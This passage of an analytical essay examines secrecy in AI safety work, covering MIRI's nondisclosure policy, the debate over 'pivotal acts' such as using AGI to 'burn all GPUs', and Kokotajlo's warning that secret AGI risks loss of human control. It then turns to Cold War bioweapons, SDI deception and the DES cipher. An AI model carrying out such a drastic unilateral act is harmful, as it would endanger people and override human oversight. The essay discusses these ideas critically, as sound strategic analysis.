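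Other critics thought the policy would hurt MIRI's friends more than its adversaries. One, who had spent much of a career around secrets, argued in an online discussion that secrecy mostly slows information down and rarely stops it. If a large company or government got hold of one of MIRI's ideas, the critic said, it would spread the idea internally, possibly very quickly, and would be much better at hiding whatever it built from it. Meanwhile, safety researchers, scattered across many small groups, would have to negotiate over what they could tell one another. The critic also thought MIRI would lose influence over anyone who might otherwise listen to its warnings, because people don't often change course without hearing the reasons in detail.

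This is a prediction, but its first half seems to me to describe correctly how small groups and large institutions differ. The difference matters less if nobody outside wants the secret, which was probably MIRI's situation in 2018.

A former MIRI researcher objected to a rule, apparently in use even before the 2018 announcement, that colleagues shouldn't ask each other what they were working on. The rule hid only who was on a secret project, and knowing that would tell a spy almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which. The former researcher inferred that the rule's real effect, and perhaps its purpose, was to isolate staff and make them easier to control. Others replied that people with security clearances live under stricter rules, and one suggested that many researchers may have preferred blanket silence because they then didn't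 have to work out what they were allowed to say. The former researcher answered that silence had been compulsory.

Neither account establishes how secrecy affected the research. The former researcher's criticism of the rule is still strong, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A rule that hides nothing useful from an adversary has only drawbacks, and people who notice it will reasonably wonder what it is for.

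MIRI's strategy then changed twice. In December 2020 it announced that its leaders thought the research directions it had been pursuing in private had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that it would prioritise policy work and public communication over technical research. Secrecy suited MIRI's earlier research, which Soares had stressed in 2018 was not meant as outreach, but secrecy is a much greater disadvantage for an organisation that wants to persuade governments.

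The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since the research was unlikely to succeed and might have failed in public too. But outsiders had no chance to spot a problem early.

### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is the best-known advocate of pivotal acts. The term now usually means a drastic one-off use of advanced AI to stop others from building dangerous AI, which gives other developers a reason to be afraid. Its original meaning was broader. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines pivotal acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". One of the entry's examples, quoted in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, is an AI that makes working digital copies of human researchers, who could then spend decades or centuries on alignment without having to rush. Such an act needn't damage anyone's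 property.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other project in the world from building a dangerous one. Persuading one company to hold back would gain perhaps six months or a year before another company or a group of open-source programmers built something lethal. He thought that "burning all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI, would work. He would accept an AGI that carried out the task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought the alternative was near-certain extinction. Someone who doesn't share that estimate would find a project run on those terms terrifying.

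### Critch's objection to the intention

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thought that merely planning such an act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group builds it safely while the world lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build it unsafely. He rejected the conclusion that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argued that long before AGI, a company would have surprising capabilities that it could show to influential people who had doubted them, and that these people could help bring in regulation.

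Critch objected to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build tools for shutting down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He didn't object to humanity having such tools. His argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

The first problem is that a developer with such a plan must hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expected these people to trust outsiders less, suspect new colleagues of disloyalty, and act rashly once they had a powerful technology. This is plausible if most of the staff know the plan. A chief executive who tells only two deputies can hire people who wouldn't tolerate that attitude, so these problems would arise only if the plan became known.

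Critch next argues that rivals find out about the plan through staff who change jobs and "other channels". He gives no example of this, but it is easy to believe when many employees know the plan. A plan that few know may leak too, for the reasons Pozen gives about deep secrets.

Third, the rivals become afraid for their property and their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Their fear depends on whether they think the planner could carry out the attack. In 2022 no developer had an AGI that could burn anyone's chips, and Critch reported that the successful laboratories he talked to (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) weren't persuaded by the case for a pivotal act. He was warning about a fear that would grow as the technology improved, and he had no example of a laboratory that was already afraid.

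The last step is that frightened rivals hurry and take more risks. I think Critch is right about this step, given the other three. If a laboratory means to shut down everybody else's projects, a rival can protect itself only by finishing first or by attacking. The step also fits the racing models, in which a team takes less care the more it would lose by a rival's victory. *Superintelligence Strategy* aims for governments to hold back instead when their data centres are under threat of sabotage. That threat is different because it applies only to projects that get too close to a dangerous AI, so a government can stay safe by stopping.

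A laboratory that announced a plan to burn its competitors' chips would frighten them at least as much as one that hid it, so the alarm comes mainly from the plan rather than the secrecy. But secrecy can hurt laboratories that have no such plan, because their rivals can't rule one out. An outside observer with access to a company's internal documents could help, though an inspection wouldn't find a plan that exists only in a few people's heads.

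Critch is a reliable witness to what people said in his circles. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously argued that AGI laboratories should shut down others by force, and he had heard many more joke about it in a way that strangers might take seriously. This shows that some individuals had the intention, and his reaction shows that a well-informed person could find it alarming, but it can't show that any developer moved faster as a result.

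### Yudkowsky's reply

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many institutions could together achieve what pivotal acts are supposed to. His example was an "AI immune system", consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that disables any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. One company could impose this by itself, or several states and companies could each design, build or install a part. Critch thought the second way was safer and easier, because it wouldn't make others fear that a single group was trying to change the world.

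Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this only sounded less frightening because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. Another commenter asked what would happen if an American system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, or falsely detected one. The target country would see such a defensive network as a weapon aimed at its territory, whoever had agreed to it.

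These are good objections to the example, but they don't answer Critch's point about intentions. Several governments could publicly negotiate a harsh arrangement without giving any laboratory a reason to fear a surprise attack from a competitor. Each country would at least know the terms and could bargain over them.

Supporters of pivotal acts had a better objection to Critch's wish to discourage talk about them. If people who think a pivotal act is necessary expect to be shunned for saying so, most will keep the view and stop saying it. Their plans will then get less criticism and become more like the secret intentions that worried Critch. He was surely right to ask people to stop making ambiguous jokes, but serious advocates do less harm by arguing openly, where others can talk them out of it.

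The two sides also disagree about whether any single act is needed. In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one participant objected that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that such a rule of thumb can't tell anyone when they have met the exception, and that AGI would destroy the world by default. The first participant replied that a team of heroes might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but that most of a nuclear power station's safety comes from many layers of protection. People who share Bensinger's expectation of disaster will think the risk of frightening rivals is worth taking. A commenter on a copy of Critch's first post on another forum conceded a year later that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, which gives a little support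 to Critch's hope for outside help.

### Which kinds of openness

Critch and Yudkowsky were arguing about plans, and Soares about research results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had worked on the racing model with Armstrong, had already argued that plans and results call for different treatment. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Bostrom expected most openness to do good in the short term. In the long term, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably still good, but openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer, and so more dangerous, around the time advanced AI arrives.

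On this analysis, MIRI should have published any result that was purely a safety technique, but it couldn't tell which results were. Plans for a pivotal act count as goals, and Bostrom's case for openness about goals works only when others can accept those goals. If they can't, openness gives them good reason to be afraid.

In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that secrecy was more dangerous than openness, though he had once thought the reverse. He thought there was a good chance that a company would build AGI before the end of the decade, and that by default it would keep this secret for some months. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought this would make humans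 more likely to lose control of the AI and would give those few people far too much power.

The older view is most persuasive if a careful developer would use its lead to slow down and make its system safer, since openness would shrink that lead. But Kokotajlo expected companies to use a secret AGI to automate their own research and quickly build even more powerful systems. In that case, a secret lead adds no safety, and secrecy excludes outside experts who might have noticed a problem. People who still trust some company to use its lead cautiously have much less reason to abandon the older view.

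Kokotajlo and Bostrom disagree less than they appear to. Kokotajlo mainly wants the public to know what the most advanced systems can do and why their makers believe they are safe, which a company can disclose without publishing its code. Bostrom was unsure whether openness about capabilities was harmful. Publishing the evidence of safety is compatible with both views, but announcing the arrival of AGI might make rivals race harder, and neither man has evidence from a real case of how rivals would react.

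### Closed projects and their mistakes

Kokotajlo's worry that too few people would check the AI is a version of an older argument. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country which develops its technology openly will eventually do better than a secretive rival because it is better at correcting errors. People correct ordinary errors without embarrassment, but some errors are "cherished" by powerful people whose prestige, careers or budgets depend on them. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, few experts know enough to object, and those who do can't call on outsiders for support, so the side with more political strength tends to win. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, which lets them spread from one secret project to the next.

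Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a while. He thought that when an open society suddenly becomes secretive in an emergency, its scientists keep their good habits and a shared sense of purpose, and he explained the American success in the Second World War this way. He expected those habits to decay if the secrecy lasted. AI developers that published freely until a few years ago could be in the same early period. If so, their present results are weak evidence of how well a closed laboratory will catch its mistakes in ten years.

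The evidence that secret organisations decay is thin. Kantrowitz offers few examples, and critics have noted that secret agencies and defence contractors have worked for decades without becoming obviously worse. Private companies develop most of their products in secret and often do well, perhaps because customers eventually judge the results. But secret organisations can hide their failures, so outsiders probably overrate them. The weaker claim that closed projects constantly miss out on criticism is much easier to defend, and Soares accepted it for MIRI when he listed the loss of outside feedback among the disadvantages of secrecy.

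Competing for customers does not protect companies against every error. If a company wrongly believes that its AI is aligned, its executives have good reasons to keep believing it, since correcting the mistake could mean shelving an expensive system and falling behind. Customers may not discover the mistake, because an AI can behave well in every ordinary use and still be unsafe when it has more power. MIRI's leaders abandoned their own secret research after about three years, so a closed group can correct an error it is attached to. But unlike such a company, MIRI had no product to launch and no investors waiting for one.

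## Secret defence programmes that rivals took for weapons programmes

A closed group can misjudge its rivals as easily as its own work. Governments have left better evidence of this than companies have, because some of their archives eventually open. During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments hid defensive work, exaggerated it, and in one case pretended to have a secret programme that did not exist. Historians can now trace some of what their rivals concluded and did.

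The evidence is better for missile defence than for biological weapons. The papers of a Soviet official who dealt with missile defence are archived at the Hoover Institution in California, so historians can compare what Soviet leaders feared with what they ordered. The Russian government still keeps its records on biological weapons classified, so historians have to rely mostly on interviews.

### The silence in the physics journals

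In early 1939 physicists still published openly on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris to hold back its results, but important papers kept appearing into 1940. American journals then stopped publishing fission research. The National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's scientific publications, as TIME reported during the war, and the *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, came out once a month instead of twice. The secret was shallow, since anyone who read the news could know that American scientists were withholding something.

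In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a senior lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He knew the field well, having discovered that uranium can split spontaneously. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research and build a bomb.

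Flyorov correctly inferred from the lack of published articles that a Western project existed. Censorship meant to keep useful results from the enemy had alerted a scientist in an allied country. But the silence may not have moved the Soviet government, which recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence reports had confirmed the project's existence. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already urged a military nuclear programme, against strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. In 1941, supporters of a Soviet bomb lacked a reason to think the sceptics were wrong, and spies could supply that much better than missing articles could.

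Fear of the bomb may not have been the main motive either. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes a large effort to steal atomic secrets under the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria. But it also reports that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought atomic bombs relatively unimportant in a full-scale war.

If American journals had kept publishing fission results, Soviet and German physicists would have learned more, and sooner. The lack of papers revealed that a project existed, but not what it had found. Secrecy probably slowed the Soviet effort more than it encouraged it.

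The censorship also covered much more than the bomb. In 1946, when the Army wanted to relax it, the editor of the *Physical Review* received a statement saying that "nearly everyone will agree that there is much that can be disclosed" (APS News, 2024). During the war, a foreign reader could not tell whether a gap in the published research hid a weapon or ordinary physics.

### An American programme that no longer existed

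A state can be alarmed by a secret programme that its rival does not have. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Meanwhile, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until it changed its position in 1971. This led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons.

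Soviet leaders, by contrast, approved a very large secret biological weapons programme some time between 1969 and 1971, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The programme would use the new techniques of genetic engineering. One reason Zilinskas gives for the decision is that Soviet leaders did not trust Nixon's announcement.

American intelligence had encouraged that distrust through a covert deception in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the US had a clandestine biological weapons programme. The summary of Raymond Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000, raises the question of whether the intelligence services had been "a little too clever". Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake",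 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

The United States had no offensive capability left after Nixon's decision, so this case separates suspicion from capability better than most. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the two historians argue that the Soviet Union seems at least to have made more of one anthrax weapon because it mistakenly believed the Americans were making it too. If so, this is a clear example of a state escalating because it wrongly thought its rival was hiding a weapon.

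The evidence for it is not strong, though. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that the deception "may have reinforced" a belief that Soviet officials already held. They interviewed about a dozen scientists from the programme, but even managers in its civilian branch lacked the clearance to learn how top decisions were made. Every scientist they interviewed from the secret laboratories had attended compulsory KGB briefings about the United States. People who made banned weapons also have a reason to remember the enemy as doing the same.

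Soviet leaders had other motives, and Zilinskas gives these more space than the deception. Their decision expanded a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had run since about 1928. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind. He reportedly said that nobody would give him money for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is authentic, but he reports a near-consensus among the former weapons scientists that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone to persuade the leadership. Ovchinnikov probably told officials that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new pathogens, but he may have raised the American threat mainly to get funding.

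The prospect of war with China might have made the Soviet government want biological weapons even if it had believed everything Washington said. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and a senior Soviet general later recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners might have doubted whether nuclear weapons were an efficient way to fight huge Chinese forces along a 4,300-kilometre border.

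The Soviet Union similarly deceived the Americans by exaggerating its military strength, which led senior US officials to believe that it had a dangerous lead in chemical weapons. Harold Brown, the defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, expected Soviet forces to use them even if the Western allies did not. General Andrian Danilevich, one of the best-informed witnesses on Soviet strategy, later said that Moscow regarded chemical weapons as a secondary means of war, for use only in retaliation. He may have been making his own side's plans look better than they were, but if he was right, the deception had led US officials to expect a chemical attack that Moscow did not intend.

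### When suspicion was correct

Anyone who argues that secrecy creates false fears has to account for Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation that served as cover for much of the Soviet biological weapons work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 research institutes and production plants that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, along with five military ones, all in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

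Biopreparat stayed fairly well hidden for almost two decades. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". The United States did not restart its own weapons programme. Like South Africa's nuclear bombs, Biopreparat is therefore a counterexample to the claim that hidden programmes provoke rivals to match them, although it could not provoke rivals while hardly anyone knew its scale.

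In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and began to describe the programme, which made it harder to conceal. The United States and Britain protested, but the Kremlin rebuffed them. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) includes translated internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials returned to denial and said that the work had been strictly defensive.

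The Soviet government was building weapons, but it described its work in the same words an honest defender would use. Outsiders who suspected the worst were roughly right. Soviet officials who suspected the Americans after 1969 were wrong, however, so suspicion isn't a good guide in general.

The programme's most important sites remain closed to outsiders, which makes it harder to judge what Russia is doing now. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that Russia might be keeping parts of the offensive programme, but also that no outsider knew what had happened in three military institutes since 1992 and that things might be better than people feared. In 2016 Zilinskas raised the possibility of a new Russian programme, partly because the institutes were still closed. These fears come partly from secrecy, but more from Russia's earlier deception. A country without that history could probably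 keep three laboratories closed to outsiders without causing nearly as much alarm.

### American biodefence projects revealed in 2001

By the late 1990s some American defenders were worried about the weapons that the Soviet programme had developed, and thought the best way to learn what they could do was to make copies. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects, which the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, lists by agency. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small plant from ordinary commercial materials to see whether it could produce microbes that imitate anthrax. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a bomblet based on a Soviet model. In what became known as Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed.

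The government said all of this was defensive. Intelligence officials told the newspaper that the CIA had feared the Soviet bomblet was for sale abroad, tried and failed to buy one, and then made a model without a fuse. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said at the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that the work was "consistent with U.S. treaty obligations". But Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) reports that some American officials had told the newspaper the research "tests the limits" of the convention. Their concern is understandable, because building a copy of a weapon to learn how to stop it looks much the same from outside as building one to have it. The main difference is what the builder intends to do next.

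Foreign governments also learned of the projects at a bad moment, because that summer the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. Journalists asked whether it had done so to protect the secret projects. Clarke replied "Absolutely not", according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, but she also said that the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense". Both answers could be true if the protocol had enough other faults, but an ally could fairly have noticed that there were secret projects for inspectors to find.

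The allies' reaction was nonetheless muted, according to the Arms Control Association. The Acronym Institute reports that officials from allied countries said in private that they would have protested openly if the attacks of 11 September, a week after the story, had not turned their anger into sympathy. Within a month of the attacks, someone had also posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and by then a secret programme to study anthrax seemed less sinister and more prudent. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the letters added to the sense of vulnerability in the United States.

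The case did some private damage to trust among allies, but no adversary is known to have escalated in response. It is impossible to say how much of the allies' anger was about concealment, because some of it concerned the rejected protocol and some may have concerned the bomblet, which would have been controversial even if the CIA had announced it.

### Declarations and visits

The usual remedy for such suspicion is to declare defensive work in advance and let outsiders inspect it. In an editorial on the three projects, the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological arms control, argued that other states would generally be reassured if states routinely declared the location and general nature of their legitimate biodefence work. If the same facts came out only through a leak, they could strengthen the position of officials in other countries who wanted to do provocative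 or forbidden research.

The claim that concealment does harm of its own is plausible for a project like Bacchus, because a declared plant that made only imitation anthrax would probably have alarmed few governments. It is less plausible for Clear Vision, because declaring a working copy of a Soviet bomblet would have invited a long argument about whether the treaty allowed it. The editors also predict what officials elsewhere might do, but give no example of officials who did it.

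The historical record of openness is mixed. Nixon renounced biological weapons very publicly, and American and foreign reporters watched the destruction of the stocks. In August 1972 four Soviet officials led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that the government was converting to cancer research. Petrovsky complained of the visit's "superficiality". A reporter for *Science* at the press conference noted that the laboratory building was still much as the Army had left it, and wondered whether the visitors still suspected that weapons research was going on.

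Zilinskas cites the visit as a sign of Soviet distrust, but it is weak evidence that visits can't reassure. By his own dating, Moscow had approved its new weapons programme before Petrovsky arrived, so it had nothing to gain by declaring itself satisfied. Still, inspecting one set of laboratories can't rule out another set elsewhere, and the American deception had led Soviet officials to suspect exactly that.

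Openness also helped the Soviet weapons designers. During the 1970s the United States declassified many papers from its old programme, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that a Soviet bomblet closely resembled a design in them. In 2001 the US government moved to reclassify many of these documents, but some had circulated fairly freely for more than 35 years.

Fear of this kind of loss explains some of the resistance to inspection. The December 2001 issue of The CBW Conventions Bulletin noted US concern that even the mild system in the draft protocol might expose its biodefence work. The journal argued that this was grounds for hope, because if a mild system could threaten to expose secret activities, states planning forbidden ones could not be confident of hiding them. It called for countries to hold more trial visits at biodefence and industrial sites, since there had been only a few. This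 seems sensible, because argument alone can't show whether a visit can settle a suspicion without giving away what the site protects.

Some accusers do not want reassurance. The Soviet Union accused the United States of using biological weapons almost continuously from 1949 to 1988, and senior Russian officers revived the false allegations in 1995, six years before Clear Vision became public. When Washington paid to convert former Soviet weapons laboratories in neighbouring countries to peaceful use, Russian officials cited those laboratories in further accusations, using an open and cooperative programme as easily as they could have used a secret one.

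### A defence announced in public

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, is a useful comparison because the United States announced it. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed to develop defences that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The Soviet leadership at once accused him of trying to remove the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Jervis had described this danger five years earlier with the example of a state that shields its own cities.

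Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the Soviet response in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. Podvig notes that Reagan's Star Wars speech came while the United States was modernising its nuclear arsenal and preparing to put missiles in Europe, so Moscow saw a coordinated attempt to upset the balance. American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet missile defences, which they thought would be most useful against a weakened American retaliation after a Soviet attack.

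Georgy Arbatov, the Kremlin's chief adviser on the United States, said in December 1985 that he had no reason to doubt that President Reagan sincerely wanted an absolute shield. But he thought that military planners had more dangerous ideas and would get their way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. More candour from Reagan could not have eased that worry, because Arbatov already believed him.

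In 1984, in one of a series of Army tests for the programme, an interceptor destroyed a target over the Pacific by colliding with it. The Army describes this as the first success of its kind. In 1993 the *New York Times* reported, citing four unnamed former Reagan officials, that the missiles had carried radio beacons to guarantee that they met. The claim is disputed. The *Independent* called the episode an alleged scientific fraud and described it as part of a policy of feeding false information to the Soviet Union.

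Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Army had planned to make near misses in the first two tests look like hits, to mislead the Soviet Union, but had dropped the plan before the third. In the fourth test, the interceptor did hit its target, which it had found with its own heat sensor. However, the Pentagon had made the target easier for that sensor to see, and had told Congress about neither this nor the deception plan. The newspaper's sources were therefore wrong about the fourth test, but right that the Army had planned a deception.

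No one has shown that the deception changed a Soviet decision. Podvig does not mention the 1984 test among the influences on Soviet decisions, and Soviet experts had good reasons to doubt American claims. The Soviet Union had tried to build lasers for missile defence and had given up its main effort in 1978 after disappointing results. Shortly after Reagan's announcement, the Soviet authorities set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, which concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of beam weapons before about 2000. In March 1986 Soviet officials could also have read in the American press that the Pentagon and the CIA were running a disinformation programme covering 15 to 20 weapons projects, including SDI, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. This gave them reason to trust later American statements about SDI less, even true ones.

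The documents show that secrecy seldom drove Soviet decisions. The speech drew little attention at first. The arms-industry commission's agenda for the third quarter of 1983 lists about 20 meetings, none on anything connected with the American plan. The clearest case of matching involved a different American weapon, an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. The US Air Force tested it twice in 1984, and the trade press reported both tests, so Soviet leaders could see the capability they were copying. They approved a similar system two weeks after the second test, but it never reached flight tests.

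The large response came in July 1985, when the Soviet government approved two broad research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Podvig traces it to the defence industry, which saw a chance to get money for its projects. Most of these had existed for years, and one of the two programmes included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite, even the Mir space station. Political leaders who worried that such systems were destabilising had no alternative to offer, and the possibility that Washington would abandon an existing arms treaty strengthened the industry's case. As with Ovchinnikov's memorandum, people who already wanted a project used the rival's work to justify it.

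Fear of SDI did hurt diplomacy. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered large cuts in its offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when the Americans refused to limit missile defence. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, later studied the summit in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* and found disinformation, missed opportunities and misunderstandings in the lead-up to it. But both leaders knew about SDI, the programme they disagreed over.

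Soviet leaders then changed course within about a year. Two days after Reykjavik they asked the military and the arms industry for ways to defeat an American shield. By July 1987 they had detailed plans for countermeasures such as missiles with shorter engine burns and weapons against the satellites the shield would depend on. Most of these were fairly cheap and used proven technology. Podvig stresses that the planners by then knew in detail what SDI systems could be expected to do, and that the plans gave the leadership the confidence to pursue arms reductions. The leadership stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty with the United States that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

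This is the best evidence in any of these cases that information can calm a rival, but the information was reassuring because SDI had turned out to be weak. Learning that the shield would work would have frightened Soviet experts. Moscow also had its own experience with the technology, and some Soviet scientists had worked closely with American colleagues on public studies of SDI. A rival without either advantage would have found it harder to tell a weak defence from a strong one.

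As the arms talks advanced, the Soviet leadership also became embarrassed by its own space weapons. Engineers had hurried to prepare a test craft for an anti-satellite laser, and early in 1987 officials cancelled onboard experiments that might have looked like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last minute, and it went ahead in May, but a software error kept the craft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared the Soviet Union a serious diplomatic setback, since its negotiators were demanding that the Americans keep such weapons out of space.

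Some of the Soviet work continued after the dispute ended. Designers had proposed a warhead that could get past an American missile shield by gliding through the atmosphere for most of its flight. Soviet crews tested it twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its answer to a new American missile-defence plan.

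## Secret changes to encryption standards

Soviet officials had to guess what went on inside American laboratories, whereas cryptographers could examine the whole design of a published encryption standard. The cryptographers still couldn't tell whether the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, had secretly made it stronger or weaker. The NSA kept quiet about the reasons for a change that improved one standard in the 1970s, and it almost certainly planted a weakness in another in the 2000s.

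### A cipher with unexplained tables

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that a thief who taps the line can record the message that authorises a payment and resend it until the machine is empty. Don Coppersmith helped design IBM's solution, which the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified data.

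DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits (ones and zeros) using a secret 56-bit key. It splits each block in half, mixes one half with part of the key, and passes the result through eight fixed tables, called substitution boxes or S-boxes. Each table turns six bits into four. DES then shuffles the output and combines it with the other half of the block. The whole process runs for sixteen rounds. The tables matter because every other step is linear, so each output bit is a simple sum of input bits. Without good tables, an attacker could find the key by solving easy equations.

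The National Bureau of Standards, which ran the project, had little cryptographic expertise and asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the bureau required that security depend only on the secrecy of the key because it planned to publish everything else. It published the whole algorithm, including the tables, but not the reasons for the numbers in them.

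That omission worried outsiders, especially since the tables had changed after IBM sent the design to Washington. Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, leading academic cryptographers, suspected that the NSA had built in a hidden weakness that only it could use. Participants at a workshop in September 1976 concluded that the algorithm was sound but complained that they couldn't assess it fully while IBM withheld the design criteria. IBM answered that the NSA had asked it not to discuss some of what the testing had revealed.

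### The short key and the Senate's findings

The critics also objected to the key length, which was public. An attacker with enough computing power can always try every key, and each bit removed from the key halves the number of keys to try. The NSA had wanted a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and the compromise was 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys.

Estimates of how long a search would take varied widely. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reports that officials at the standards bureau estimated 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants at an earlier workshop, in August 1976, thought that a special-purpose computer costing $10 to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years, and that building the computer would take two to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in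 a day.

The committee investigated whether the NSA had weakened DES and harassed academic researchers. It found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. The full study was classified, however, so people who distrusted assurances based on secret evidence could not check this one either.

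Participants later gave accounts that are hard to reconcile. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reported that Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, said that year, "We had to change the S-boxes" so that they would withstand practical attacks. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, insisted that the NSA had dictated nothing. Both could be roughly right if the agency identified the problem and IBM fixed it, but George found that even the evaluation teams' notes conflicted.

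In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned a professional society of engineers that some of its members' publications might break export rules. The committee also concluded, correctly, that he had acted on his own. But the NSA was looking for ways to keep cryptographic research from becoming public, and one option it considered was using the same export rules. Critics were wrong to think the agency was behind the letter, but they had a fairly good idea of what it wanted.

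### What the tables were protecting against

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Mixing the same key bits into both messages leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key.

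The tables interrupt this because a given difference going into a table can produce several differences coming out, and the attacker has to guess which. If one outcome were much more common than the others, the attacker could predict the difference through most of the rounds, pick out the pairs of messages that matched, and deduce the key from them.

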